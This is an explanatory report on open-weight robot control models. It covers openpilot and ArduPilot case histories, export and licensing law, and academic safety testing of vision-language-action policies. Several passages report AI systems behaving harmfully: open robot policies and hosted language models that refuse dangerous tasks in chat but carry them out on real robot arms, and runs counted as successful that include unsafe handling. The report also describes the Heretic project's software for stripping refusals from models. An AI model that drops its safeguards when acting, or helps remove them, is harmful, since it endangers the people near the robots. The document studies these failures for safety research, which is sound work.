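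NHTSA had not reached a conclusion or ordered a recall by early October. It has confirmed that the comma.ai system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", but a device can be switched on while the driver steers. A feature on 凤凰网 points out that in some cars openpilot only steers, and the manufacturer's cruise control does the braking. A failure to brake in those cars might not be caused by openpilot.

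Nobody can tell from the available figures whether openpilot makes driving safer or more dangerous, because there are so few deaths and the number of miles is so uncertain. Three deaths in 100 million miles would be well above the rate for all US driving, which is a little over one. But comma.ai published its count of more than 100 million miles before the Louisiana crash, so the current total is higher by an unknown amount, and openpilot was engaged for only about 56% of the miles in that count. NHTSA may not know of every fatal crash, and people use driver assistance mostly on highways, which are safer per mile than other roads.

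Closed software has failed in the same way. NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in 2021 after 11 reports of Teslas hitting parked emergency vehicles. It eventually found 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 14 deaths (Fortune, 2024). Openness therefore can't be the main reason these systems hit parked vehicles, although it may affect how easily a company can correct the problem.

Tesla responded with a recall to strengthen the system that checks whether drivers are paying attention, and it could send the change to its cars as a software update. comma.ai could make a similar change to the official openpilot, but it could not install it on devices running a fork, and a fork's developer could remove it.

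### Control over forks

comma.ai's rules for openpilot forks forbid developers from disabling or weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering and braking. If developers change the safety code, they can't use the openpilot name, and their version must still pass all of comma.ai's safety tests. The penalty for breaking the rules is a ban from comma.ai's servers for the developer and everyone who uses the fork.

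The company has enforced the ban, but at least one fork, the Korean Apilot, remained available. Its developers told users that comma.ai had listed the fork as unsafe, probably because of changes to driver monitoring, and would ban any device that uploaded data while running it. They advised anyone with doubts to install the official version. People who accepted the ban could still download Apilot and drive with it, but without comma.ai's online services. The company therefore stopped receiving data from the drivers it probably had most reason to worry about.

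Physical Intelligence would find even this difficult. A person running π0 on a robot arm doesn't need an account with the company, so the company has no service to withdraw.

### Whom the regulator pursued

In both 2016 and 2026, NHTSA dealt with the company that sold the device. In 2016 it acted before the first sale. In 2026 it named openpilot as well as the hardware, and it included the Louisiana crash even though someone else had modified the software. A company with a product and an office is much easier to investigate than a scattered group of volunteers, and it can repair or recall what it has sold.

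The research disclaimer didn't protect comma.ai from investigation. In its reasons for investigating, NHTSA quoted the company's advertising, including "hands free driving for the car you already have" and a claim that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention. A regulator has good reason to give advertisements more weight than disclaimers when judging how people will use a machine. NVIDIA took a similar risk when it called GR00T N1.7 "factory-floor ready" and left out its earlier functional-safety warning. Whether a disclaimer can protect a developer in court is a separate question of liability law.

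NHTSA could investigate because it learned of the crashes from a driver's complaint, police, and reports that companies must file when a car crashes with driver assistance in use. comma.ai filed such a report on the Louisiana crash and could tell roughly what software the device was running. Developers of open robot policies have no similar reporting system, so a comparable series of robot accidents could take longer to notice.

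Autoware, a more ambitious open-source driving system than openpilot, came out of Nagoya University in Japan in 2015. Its code is now under the Apache 2.0 license, which is about as permissive as openpilot's. Autoware's main users are universities and companies that equip whole vehicles, such as slow shuttle buses, and seek official approval for the routes they serve. The two systems differ in risk mostly because of who installs the software and what they have to prove before using it on a public road.

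### ArduPilot in Ukraine

ArduPilot began around 2007 as software for hobby aircraft. It keeps a drone level, holds its position and flies it along a planned route, and it can also control boats, submarines and ground vehicles. Its GPLv3 license lets anyone use and change the code but requires people who distribute modified versions to share their source code. PX4, the other major open autopilot, has a BSD license, which lets companies keep their changes private, and neither license forbids military use.

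ArduPilot's developers object to the weaponization of systems that run their software. Their code of conduct from January 2018 asks them not to "knowingly support or facilitate" it (ArduPilot, 2018). They must not add code for weapons or help design or test an armed drone, even in their private work. The project can reject contributions and ban people who break these rules. ArduPilot has since also instructed AI coding assistants never to write code that supports weaponization.

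These rules apply to people who work on ArduPilot, not to people who download it. In the project's forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user asked the developers about military drones in the Middle East. Someone replied on behalf of the team that people had used ArduPilot as a weapon in numerous conflicts, and that the developers could do little except refuse to support or advertise such projects. Another member was uneasy about a harmless feature that lets a drone drop bags of flour on a target, because calculating when to release a bag is the same problem as calculating when to release a bomb.

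The best-known military use came on June 1, 2025, when Ukraine's security service launched small drones from inside Russia against bombers and other aircraft at five airbases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) reports that the drones damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of the bases, and that the attack on the fifth failed when the munitions exploded on the way. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* first reported that footage released by the security service showed ArduPilot in use. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the drones relied on ArduPilot for navigation and could continue along their paths autonomously.

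Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, was amazed that software he had launched from his basement 18 years earlier was used in Ukraine's drone strikes. Another creator, Jason Short, wrote that he had "just wanted to make flying robots", according to The Verge Today's *Ukraine used open source software to carry out its drone strikes*. PX4's creator, Lorenz Meier, by contrast, has taken on military work. His company, Auterion, agreed in 2025 to supply about 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian attack drones.

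Many people would not call Ukraine's strikes misuse, since Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion. An ArduPilot user made a similar point on the forum about defending civilians. But the same files are available to the Russian army and to armed groups under the same license. A developer who publishes robot weights also has to accept that armies on both sides of a war may use them.

ArduPilot's openness probably wasn't essential to the attack, since Ukraine has its own drone industry and could have bought or written an autopilot. But the free one saved work, and hobbyists around the world had tested it for years.

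Hardware sellers have somewhat more control. Holybro, which makes flight controllers for these autopilots, refuses to sell products for use in weapons or military drones, or to customers in Russia and several other countries, according to its *Code of Conduct*. A buyer can lie about the purpose or go through a reseller, but Holybro can at least turn down an order. This gives some support to Palma's argument for controlling physical parts, though armies have obtained the parts anyway. Robot makers took a similar position in a 2022 open letter against weaponization, which Open Robotics helped write.

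### Export rules and published code

Export rules appear never to have restricted the published code of ArduPilot or PX4. The main US export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses exempt most published software, meaning software anyone can get and share without restriction. The rules for military technology have a similar exemption for information in the public domain. An American engineer could therefore post an autopilot online for the whole world, but would probably need a license to help a foreign army turn it into a weapon. ArduPilot's developers set themselves a similar but stricter rule, which forbids such help altogether.

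Despite the exemption, the government still controls some published encryption software. In 2020, the Commerce Department also brought under its rules computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to produce a gun. The gun-file rule is an important precedent for robotics because it shows that the government can control a published file when a machine can use it to make something dangerous. But a similar rule for robots would be much harder to write, because a robot policy or an autopilot has many uses, while a gun file has one obvious purpose.

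Under the present exemption, anyone who can download π0 in the United States can most likely send it abroad without a license. Export rules still apply to Google's On-Device models, which aren't published because only selected testers can get them. This difference probably has little practical effect for now, since ordinary commercial software can go to most countries without a license. If the US government decided to control robot models, it could start with the restricted ones under its existing rules, even though those are the ones whose developers already know who has them.

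In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a similar rule for AI in general. It covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but not published weights. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

### How well the comparison fits robot policies

openpilot is closer to a VLA than it may seem. Its driving model is a neural network that learned from recordings of people, and nobody can read it line by line. What people can inspect is the panda's code, which is short and conventional. A robot maker could copy this arrangement with a controller that enforced the same limits whatever checkpoint the owner installed.

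Choosing the limits would be much harder for robots than for cars. Cars do one job on fairly similar roads, and engineers had agreed on standards for driver assistance before openpilot adopted them. A household arm can safely move fast when wiping an empty table, but not when holding a knife beside a child. A limit slow enough for the knife would make the robot frustratingly slow at everything else, and the controller can't distinguish the two situations unless it has its own sensors. Stopping isn't always safe either, because a humanoid that stops balancing will fall over, though an arm fixed to a bench can usually stop safely.

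The comparison is also weak because a household robot may be supervised less closely than a car. A driver sits in the car, can reach the brake pedal, and will probably be hurt in a crash. A robot's owner may be in another room, and people will want robots largely so that they don't have to watch the work being done. The five crashes suggest that even drivers, whose own lives are at risk, don't always supervise reliably.

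Ordinary code is also easier to repair and test than model weights. If comma.ai corrects an error in the panda's code, a fork's developer can usually copy the corrected lines. If Physical Intelligence corrected π0, the publisher of a fine-tuned version would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and retest the result. ArduPilot's developers run proposed changes through simulated flights, and the same test should give much the same result each time. But a robot policy can pass every available test and still behave unpredictably when somebody rewords the instruction or moves a lamp.

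Armies will probably take longer to want open VLAs than the history of open drone software suggests. A small drone can carry an explosive to a target with little more than a planned route, and ArduPilot was already good at following one. The comparison with drones will become more relevant as open policies get better at controlling humanoids and four-legged robots, which can carry things across ground that people use.

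openpilot's early record would have been a poor guide to its later one. In 2017 its 73 users and the roughly 1,000 people with comma.ai's dashcam app had together recorded a little over 1 million miles. Even at a rate of three deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of a death over that distance would have been only about 3%. Open robot policies are at a similarly early stage, with many of them running on small arms that can hardly hurt anyone, so the absence of known serious injuries says very little about what would happen with tens of thousands of stronger robots.

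## What independent safety researchers have done with open robot weights

Supporters of open weights argue that outsiders will find faults a developer has missed. Since 2025 researchers, most of them at universities, have tested this by examining OpenVLA, π0, GR00T and SmolVLA and retraining some of them. They found that some policies ignored their instructions and some completed a task but hit things on the way. But developers could have enabled most of these discoveries without publishing weights, and there appears to be no public case in which one of the discoveries led to a change in a released model or a working robot.

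### Faults that success rates hide

Developers often quote success rates on LIBERO, whose simulated tasks have standard camera positions and lighting. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with public checkpoints, altering one feature of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Model | Standard scene | Camera moved | Different starting pose | Lighting changed | Instruction reworded |
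|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 26.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 63.3% |

Someone could therefore make a reliable π0 fail about five times in six by mounting the camera a little to one side. Adding a camera on the robot's wrist is a cheap partial remedy. Policies that also used a wrist camera coped much better with changes in lighting, and three of them still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time when the outside camera showed only black.

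The most worrying result is that instructions seemed to have little effect on what the robot did. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well on one group of tasks without instructions as with them. When they told policies to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup anyway. The policies had apparently learned which movement went with which scene. A household robot with the same fault might pick up a knife even when told to take the spoon instead.

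Later models are more robust. π0.5 scored 84.6% over all the LIBERO-Plus changes, the highest of the 14 models in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). But the success rate of the model in *ΔWAM* (2026) still fell from 98.2% in standard scenes to 60.9% with the camera moved and 58.4% with the objects rearranged.

Fei and colleagues measured whether a robot finished its task. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, measured what else it did along the way. They ran 24 policies in simulated tabletop and kitchen scenes and counted a run as unsafe if it broke any of up to eight rules. For example, the robot must not:

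- press on something with more than 200 newtons, about the weight of a 20-kilogram object;
- push an object it was not asked to move by more than 5 millimeters;
- tilt an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees, unless the task requires it.

Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but each broke a rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. Policies that completed more tasks were not reliably safer. GR00T N1.7 completed 94.2% of the tasks and OpenVLA only 69.4%, but 77.4% of OpenVLA's runs were safe, compared with 72.0% of N1.7's. N1.7 also had fewer safe runs than NVIDIA's older N1.6. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had by far the highest success rate, 81.9%, but nearly half of its successful runs were unsafe.

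These percentages are not injury rates. The simulated scenes contain no people, the simulator estimates forces imprecisely, and nudging a salt shaker 6 millimeters counts as a violation. On one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a rule, so the task or the rule may be flawed. Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real SO-101 arm, where 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe. The main finding, that runs counted as successful can include rough handling, probably holds outside the simulator.

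### Looking inside the network

Those tests examine only the policy's inputs and outputs. Anyone who has the weights can also record a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns an image into a command. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that the work on several influential earlier robot systems, including ALOHA, did not analyze what the networks represented internally.

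*SAFE* (2025) predicts failure from the activations in the last layer of OpenVLA, π0 or π0-FAST, which are the numbers the model converts into a command. A very small second network, trained on recordings of successful and failed runs, uses them to keep a running failure score. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot can stop or call a person. The user chooses the acceptable false-alarm rate. At 10%, at most one in ten successful runs on similar tasks should set off the alarm.

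The researchers measured how often the detector gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one. It averaged 78% on simulated tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tested it on a real Franka arm running Physical Intelligence's DROID version of π0-FAST, using 60 recorded runs of each of 13 tasks.

*SAFE* also compares its approach with a method that needs only the policy's outputs, not its weights. This method samples ten possible actions at each step and measures how much their gripper commands differ. It averaged 71%, and on π0 in LIBERO it slightly beat the detector that used activations, 75% to 73%. Its main disadvantage is speed, since producing ten actions makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST more than twice as slow, whereas reading activations takes less than a millisecond. Failure detection was therefore possible without the weights,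 but access to them made it faster and somewhat more accurate.

Both methods detect when a task is going wrong, not when the robot is dangerous. A robot that freezes has failed harmlessly, while the detector may classify handing a hot pan to the wrong person as a success.

Other researchers change the model's activations. Part of each layer in π0's backbone computes a sum $\sum_i a_i(x)\,w_i$, where the vectors $w_i$ are fixed and the activations $a_i(x)$ depend on the images and instruction $x$. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) identified the words most closely associated with each vector and grouped vectors related to ideas such as "slow" or "up". They set the activations of one group to a constant while the robot was working.

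In simulation, the "fast" group made OpenVLA's movements about 28% larger on average than the "slow" group did. On a real UR5 arm running π0-FAST, the "low" group made the robot carry a toy penguin closer to the table. The "slow" group made the commanded movements smaller, but the "high" and "fast" groups made little difference. Adding the corresponding word to the written instruction had a weaker effect than changing the activations.

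In the speed experiment, Häon and colleagues recorded the slower commands but had the arm carry out the normal ones, so they did not show that a slowed robot still finishes its work. They also warn that a group could combine "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed a more precise version. They used simple formulas to read information about the robot's state and next action from the activations of four VLAs, then adjusted the activations just enough to keep a reading within a chosen range. With these adjustments, π0.5 kept within the range better, in simulation and on a DROID arm, and could still do the tasks. The method added about 1% to computing time.

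A low-level controller can limit speed or height more dependably than either method, and it doesn't need access to the model's weights. Steering would be more valuable for qualities a controller can't measure, such as gentleness with a fragile object, but nobody seems to have shown that yet.

Access to activations also helps explain faults. Fei and colleagues could show that policies ignored their instructions, but not where in the network the instructions stopped affecting the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) investigates this by tracing how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process altered instructions. Knowing where the fault occurs might let a developer repair it instead of just collecting more data.

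### Training policies to be safer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, built safety into the training itself. A simulated robot looks for objects in a house and picks them up. It earns reward $R$ for completing tasks and incurs a cost $C_i$ for each type of unsafe event, such as knocking over fragile objects or touching a hot stove. Training minimizes

$$-R + \sum_i \lambda_i C_i,$$

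where the multiplier $\lambda_i$ grows while the policy exceeds its limit for that cost. The robot therefore learns to meet the limits first and then to succeed as often as it can within them.

The safety-trained policy had a total safety cost 83.58% lower than a policy trained only for success, and its success rate was 3.85% higher. The gap was widest on tasks the robots could not complete. There, the ordinary policy kept bumping into things and had an average safety cost of 71.7, while the safety-trained policy mostly stopped without incident, with a cost of 2.2.

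Zhang and colleagues started from SPOC, a policy trained in simulation, not from π0, GR00T or SmolVLA. Their only evidence from real hardware is a demonstration of one pickup task. *SafeVLA* is therefore evidence that having a trainable model is useful, but it provides little evidence about the releases from Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA or Hugging Face. *VLSA* (2025) argues that *SafeVLA*'s training penalty discourages unsafe behavior without ruling it out, and proposes a separate layer that enforces constraints while the robot runs. *ShieldVLA* (2026) reports safety costs 57% lower on average than *SafeVLA*'s. Zhang and colleagues had published their models, data and test environment, which makes such improvements easier.

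Fan and colleagues retrained π0.5, one of the major open models. They had it attempt simulated tasks 1,600 times and assembled 607 pairs of successful runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run that began from the same position. After they trained the model to prefer the safe run in each pair, the share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

A policy that handles every object gently can also cause serious harm by following a user's instructions. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) gave 13 policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1, instructions that would hurt someone or start a fire if carried out, and the policies rarely stayed still. The test covered only the commands each policy produced from a single starting image, so it does not show that the robots would have carried out the instructions in full.

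*HazardArena* found that π0, after learning only safe tasks, completed hazardous ones on a real Franka arm 39.6% of the time. Refusal training, which had already worked in simulation, cut that rate to 0.4%. This is probably the most practical result from open robot weights, because developers could apply refusal training before release.

Researchers have also found that attackers can make open VLAs misbehave. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) surveys this work. Published weights make such weaknesses easier to find and exploit.

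### Which studies needed the weights

| Study | Main models | Where tested | Access the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Ten, including OpenVLA and π0 | Simulation | Outputs |
| Fan and colleagues, safety test | 24, including π0.5, GR00T and SmolVLA | Simulation, small test on SO-101 | Outputs |
| Fan and colleagues, retraining | π0.5 | Simulation | Weights the user can train |
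| *SAFE* | OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST | Simulation and Franka arm | Activations |
| Häon and colleagues | OpenVLA, π0-FAST | Simulation and UR5 arm | Ability to read weights and change activations |
| Zhang and colleagues | SPOC | Simulation, one real demonstration | Weights the user can train |

The two studies that found the most faults needed only the models' outputs, so a developer could have hosted its model and let the researchers connect it to their simulator. The developer would also have had to fine-tune the model on LIBERO's demonstrations, or let the researchers do so, because policies normally train on them before they are tested. The studies that needed more access could have been done under a private agreement. Google already lets its trusted testers fine-tune On-Device, and a developer could offer selected laboratories a service that returns activations along with commands.

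Some safety research doesn't need access to the model's internals. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner et al., 2025) describes a safety layer that restricts the actions of any general-purpose policy without retraining it. In a demonstration with a robot playing air hockey, the layer kept the arm from hitting its surroundings.

In practice, though, open weights allowed much more than these alternatives would have. Fan and colleagues compared 24 policies from many developers under the same rules, and two of NVIDIA's models looked worse than older or simpler ones. With closed models, they would have needed permission from every company, and a company that expected a poor result could have refused. Another laboratory can also repeat the comparison years later, because published checkpoints stay the same, whereas a company can replace or withdraw a hosted model at any time.

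### What outsiders know about closed models

Outsiders have nevertheless found serious faults in closed models that control robots. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when answering in writing. When six of them controlled a real pair of robot arms by choosing positions for the grippers, they refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every written request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

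Sun and colleagues could also investigate the causes, because these models write notes as they work. GPT-6 Sol never recognized a doll as a doll. Other models read the labels on bleach and ammonia and still tried to mix them. In 174 runs where a model went along with heating the can, no model mentioned pressure or explosion, though the same models cite these dangers in conversation.

This kind of research is becoming routine. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a free test system that can evaluate an additional model on real arms in three to eight hours. Researchers can also find remedies through hosted access. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), a model attempted all 15 hazardous instructions while controlling a robot. When the researchers asked it about instructions before the first movement, it declined all 15 hazardous ones and accepted all 15 harmless ones. A robot maker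 could add that question to its software without access to the weights.

These studies examine general-purpose models that any developer can use. Google's VLAs are not available in this way, and a search of research preprints in late 2026 found no independent safety study of them, only papers from Google. One of these, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), used a video generator to create scenes with hidden hazards and predict what a Gemini Robotics policy would do in them. Google DeepMind also says it is developing systems that automatically search its robot models for weaknesses.

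Google's own reasoning suggests that outsiders need access to the action models too. The Veo paper distinguishes instructions that are plainly dangerous, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, from situations in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. A separate filter can catch the plainly dangerous instructions, but the researchers had to run the policy to test the other situations. Outsiders who can use only Google's reasoning models can't do that. A VLA that outputs only actions, such as On-Device 2, also wouldn't produce notes like those Sun and colleagues read, so finding out why it failed would probably require its activations.

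Google could allow such tests while keeping its weights secret. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a trial in which Google placed the weights of a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a sealed computing environment. The model answered safety questions that no model had processed before, and neither side had to disclose its weights or questions to the other. A simulated robot test could run the same way. For real robots, evaluators need to see only what the robot does, so a developer could follow Atreya and colleagues, whose evaluators compared pairs of policies without knowing which was which.

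Google's restrictions on access are the most likely reason for the lack of outside studies, since outsiders have studied open VLAs and hosted language models many times in two years. But there may be other causes. Few researchers do such studies on any robot model, and Sinha and colleagues describe testing robots for misuse as still at an early stage. Testers may also have reported problems to Google privately.

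### Whether the findings carry over or changed anything

Detailed results transfer poorly even between similar open models. π0 and π0-FAST share a developer and a backbone, but when the camera was moved, π0's score fell by 78 percentage points and π0-FAST's by only 19. Häon and colleagues found that the meaning of an internal vector can shift from one model to the next. π0's results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how Gemini Robotics 2.5 would perform with a moved camera.

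The general lessons carry over better. Open VLAs and closed language models both carried out dangerous instructions on real robots. π0 did so because it had never learned to refuse, and the closed models did so because the refusals they had learned in conversation did not extend to movement. Google can apply a lesson like that, or a test like LIBERO-Plus, to its own models, so open research may benefit even people who use closed robots.

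It is much harder to find a robot that this research has made safer. None of the main studies describes Physical Intelligence, NVIDIA or Hugging Face revising a released model in response. Physical Intelligence released the π0.5 weights in September 2025, a month before Fei and colleagues published LIBERO-Plus, so the model's good score on that test was not a response to it. So far, the research has most clearly influenced other researchers, who now use LIBERO-Plus to judge new models. Fan and colleagues trained a safer version of π0.5 as an experiment, but people who download π0.5 from Physical Intelligence don't get that version.

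Two years is little time for this research, and some of the most useful results are only months old. Still, the argument for openness depends on developers or robot makers acting on what outsiders find, and corrections to open weights reach users slowly. Developers could at least publish a safety rate beside the success rate on each model card, since Fan and colleagues have shown how to calculate one from the same simulated runs.

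## Whether use restrictions on downloaded weights can be enforced

A robot model's license can forbid military use, but the developer has little power over someone who already has the weights. Copyright may not protect weights, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. No court appears to have enforced a use restriction on open weights in a public case. Developers have had more success getting websites to remove copies. Some companies also obey terms that a court might not enforce.

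### Copyright in numbers that nobody wrote

Open-source software licenses depend on copyright. The law forbids copying a program without permission, and the license grants permission on certain conditions. Copyright applies to everyone, so the owner can enforce it even against someone who never agreed to the license.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US copyright probably does not cover model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the training data and method, an automated process sets the weights' values. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

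One objection is that copyright protects compiled software, which also consists of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, but nobody wrote an original version of the weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* adds that high-level control of training might be enough to make someone the author, but that the functional nature of weights is a harder problem. McCabe's *Shadow Derivatives* (2026) also calls weights functional, and argues that companies have gained exclusive control in other ways even though copyright excludes weights.

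Robot developers may have a slightly better claim to copyright in their weights than language model developers, who collect much of their data from the web. Physical Intelligence, for example, recorded most of π0's training data itself. But owning the recordings would not necessarily give it copyright in the weights.

If copyright doesn't cover weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, so SmolVLA's missing license matters less. But Google's restrictions on π0 would then bind only people who agreed to them.

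### Contract and termination

A contract requires acceptance. The best evidence of acceptance is a download page that requires the user to click "I agree", but many people get weights without seeing one. Henderson and Lemley show a Hugging Face page where Stability AI, which makes image generators, offered a model without linking to any terms.

Even a valid contract doesn't bind whoever receives the file next. Google requires anyone who shares models such as π0 to include its Gemma terms, but this works only until someone passes the model on without them.

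Federal copyright law can also override a contract that amounts to a private version of copyright. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing models are the most likely to be overridden this way. A ban on using the model for weapons would be more likely to survive because it concerns dangerous conduct more than copying. The developer would still struggle to prove a financial loss, particularly if it had given the model away.

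Many licenses end the user's rights after a breach, and some require the user to delete the model. If copyright covers the weights, a user who keeps copying them after losing those rights infringes the copyright. If it doesn't, the developer can sue only for breach of contract. The developer can't delete the file from the user's computer in either case.

Anti-hacking law is unlikely to help developers enforce use restrictions. Henderson and Lemley argue that a user who removes safeguards from downloaded weights has not broken into anything, because the developer supplied the whole model. Removing a guardrail from GR00T N1.7 might therefore end the user's license without being a computer crime.

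If Google makes testers keep the weights of Gemini Robotics On-Device confidential, trade secret law may also protect the weights, even against an outsider who knowingly acquires a stolen copy. A developer gives up that protection when it publishes its weights.

### Gates, takedowns and refusal of support

A gated download requires users to identify themselves and accept terms before they get the file. This strengthens a contract claim and gives the developer a record of whom to contact, but a single user can upload an ungated copy.

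A developer can ask a hosting site to remove an unauthorized copy of its weights. Sites usually act on a copyright notice without waiting for a court to rule on the claim, so this can work even while it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. In March 2023, after the weights of its first LLaMA model had leaked, Meta (2023) sent GitHub such a notice, which GitHub applied to a network of 403 repositories. The dispute concerned unauthorized copying rather than how anyone had used the model.

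A developer can also withhold updates, technical help or online services, as comma.ai does with unsafe forks of openpilot. A company with many robots in use might not want to lose access to the next version of a policy, even if its current version runs offline.

### Responsible-AI licenses and the objection to them

Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, let people use and modify a model but forbid specified uses. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that such licenses can make ethical guidelines legally enforceable and help establish norms alongside legislation. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted them by the end of 2023, including GRID, a robotics model.

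In a later study, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found behavioral restrictions on 12.1% of the nearly 650,000 licensed models they examined on Hugging Face. They had also built a website that generates custom licenses from 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. Among 308 licenses that people created there, clauses on activities that risk death or injury were the least popular. McDuff and colleagues suggest that people found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm, and expect these clauses to become more common as AI spreads to robots.

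The Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's standard for software licenses, prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor, so an open-source license can't exclude businesses, genetics laboratories or armies. A license with a weapons ban therefore isn't an open-source license, even if its other terms are permissive.

The rule has practical reasons behind it. A ban on military use would cover an army's bomb-disposal robot as well as a robot that carries a rifle. Each developer would write a different list of banned uses, and a company that combined several models would have to obey every list. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, says in TechTarget's *A legal minefield* that custom model licenses carry a legal risk that real open-source licenses don't.

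Slashdot's *FSF* reports a more fundamental objection from the Free Software Foundation, that Meta's license for Llama 3.1 claims powers only elected governments should exercise. Henderson and Lemley also prefer legislation, though they see some value in narrow restrictions on harmful uses. The foundation's objection is weaker where no law exists yet, as may be the case for some armed robots, but even there a private license is a poor substitute for law if nobody can enforce it.

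### The enforcement record

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its AI terms, although users broke them regularly. Companies had suspended accounts on their own services, but they cannot cut off a user who has already downloaded the weights.

The closest case since then involves Heretic, a project whose software removes refusals from language models. In May 2026 Meta sent the project a legal notice, and it removed its modified Llama models from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The project also set up a mirror of its software in Germany and began work on making its models available without relying on any single host.

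AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* notes that Meta's exact claims were not public. Meta may have relied on a ban on removing safety measures, since the Llama 3.2 license contains one. The notice shows that a developer can get models taken down without going to court. It doesn't show that a court would have agreed with Meta, or that people who already had the models stopped using them.

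### How often the terms survive copying

People who build on a model often drop its license restrictions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licenses of popular models with those of the GitHub projects that used them. In 35.5% of 362,424 pairings, the project's license conflicted with the model's. When a model had an AI-specific license, which often restricts use, only 0.4% of projects kept its obligations.

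Those figures probably overstate the number of real breaches, because the researchers searched for code that loads a model by name, and a project can include such code without distributing the weights. A European Commission tool that doesn't account for AI-specific restrictions found conflicts in only 3.2% of the pairings.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that licenses tended to become more permissive as people modified one another's models. Some people had released versions of models licensed only for noncommercial use under the MIT license, which allows sale.

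People often fail to meet even the simple conditions of permissive licenses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026) found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the license text. Only 5.75% of applications that used models with complete notices preserved those notices. Much of this is probably carelessness, but someone who receives a model without its terms can't know what they forbid.

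### A restricted model on an armed robot

Suppose a developer publishes a robot policy behind a click-through form. The license forbids use on armed robots and requires users to pass the ban on to anyone who receives the model from them. A packaging company accepts the terms, fine-tunes the model to handle boxes, and publishes the result under Apache 2.0. A security contractor downloads that version and runs it on a four-legged robot armed with a rifle.

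| | Packaging company | Security contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Did it accept the weapons ban? | Yes | No |
| What did it do wrong under the license? | It removed the ban and changed the license | It used the model on an armed robot, but never agreed not to |
| Claim if copyright covers weights | Infringement and breach of contract | Infringement |
| Claim if copyright doesn't cover weights | Breach of contract | Probably none |
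| Who could detect it? | Anyone who compares the two models | Someone with access to the robot or the contractor's records |

The packaging company broke its promise to pass on the ban, but it did not arm a robot. The developer could demand that the company correct the license or remove the model, and could ask the hosting site to act if the company refused. Neither step would affect the contractor's copy.

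If copyright covers the weights, the contractor is infringing even though it relied on the Apache 2.0 label, because the packaging company could not grant rights it didn't have. If copyright doesn't cover them, the developer probably has no claim against the contractor. The packaging company has no claim either, since Apache 2.0 allows military use.

The developer could find the mislabeled upload by searching Hugging Face for versions of its model. If the packaging company had hidden the origin, comparing the weights might reveal it, because fine-tuning often changes them only slightly. But a video of the armed robot would not show which policy it was running. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking whether users obey behavioral restrictions "severely lacking". Scanning code can show that someone uses a model, but often not what they use it for.

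The robot's manufacturer may be better able to enforce use restrictions than the model's developer. It can recognize its own machine in a video, may know who bought it, and can refuse to repair or update it. Injury claims don't depend on whether anyone breached the model's license.

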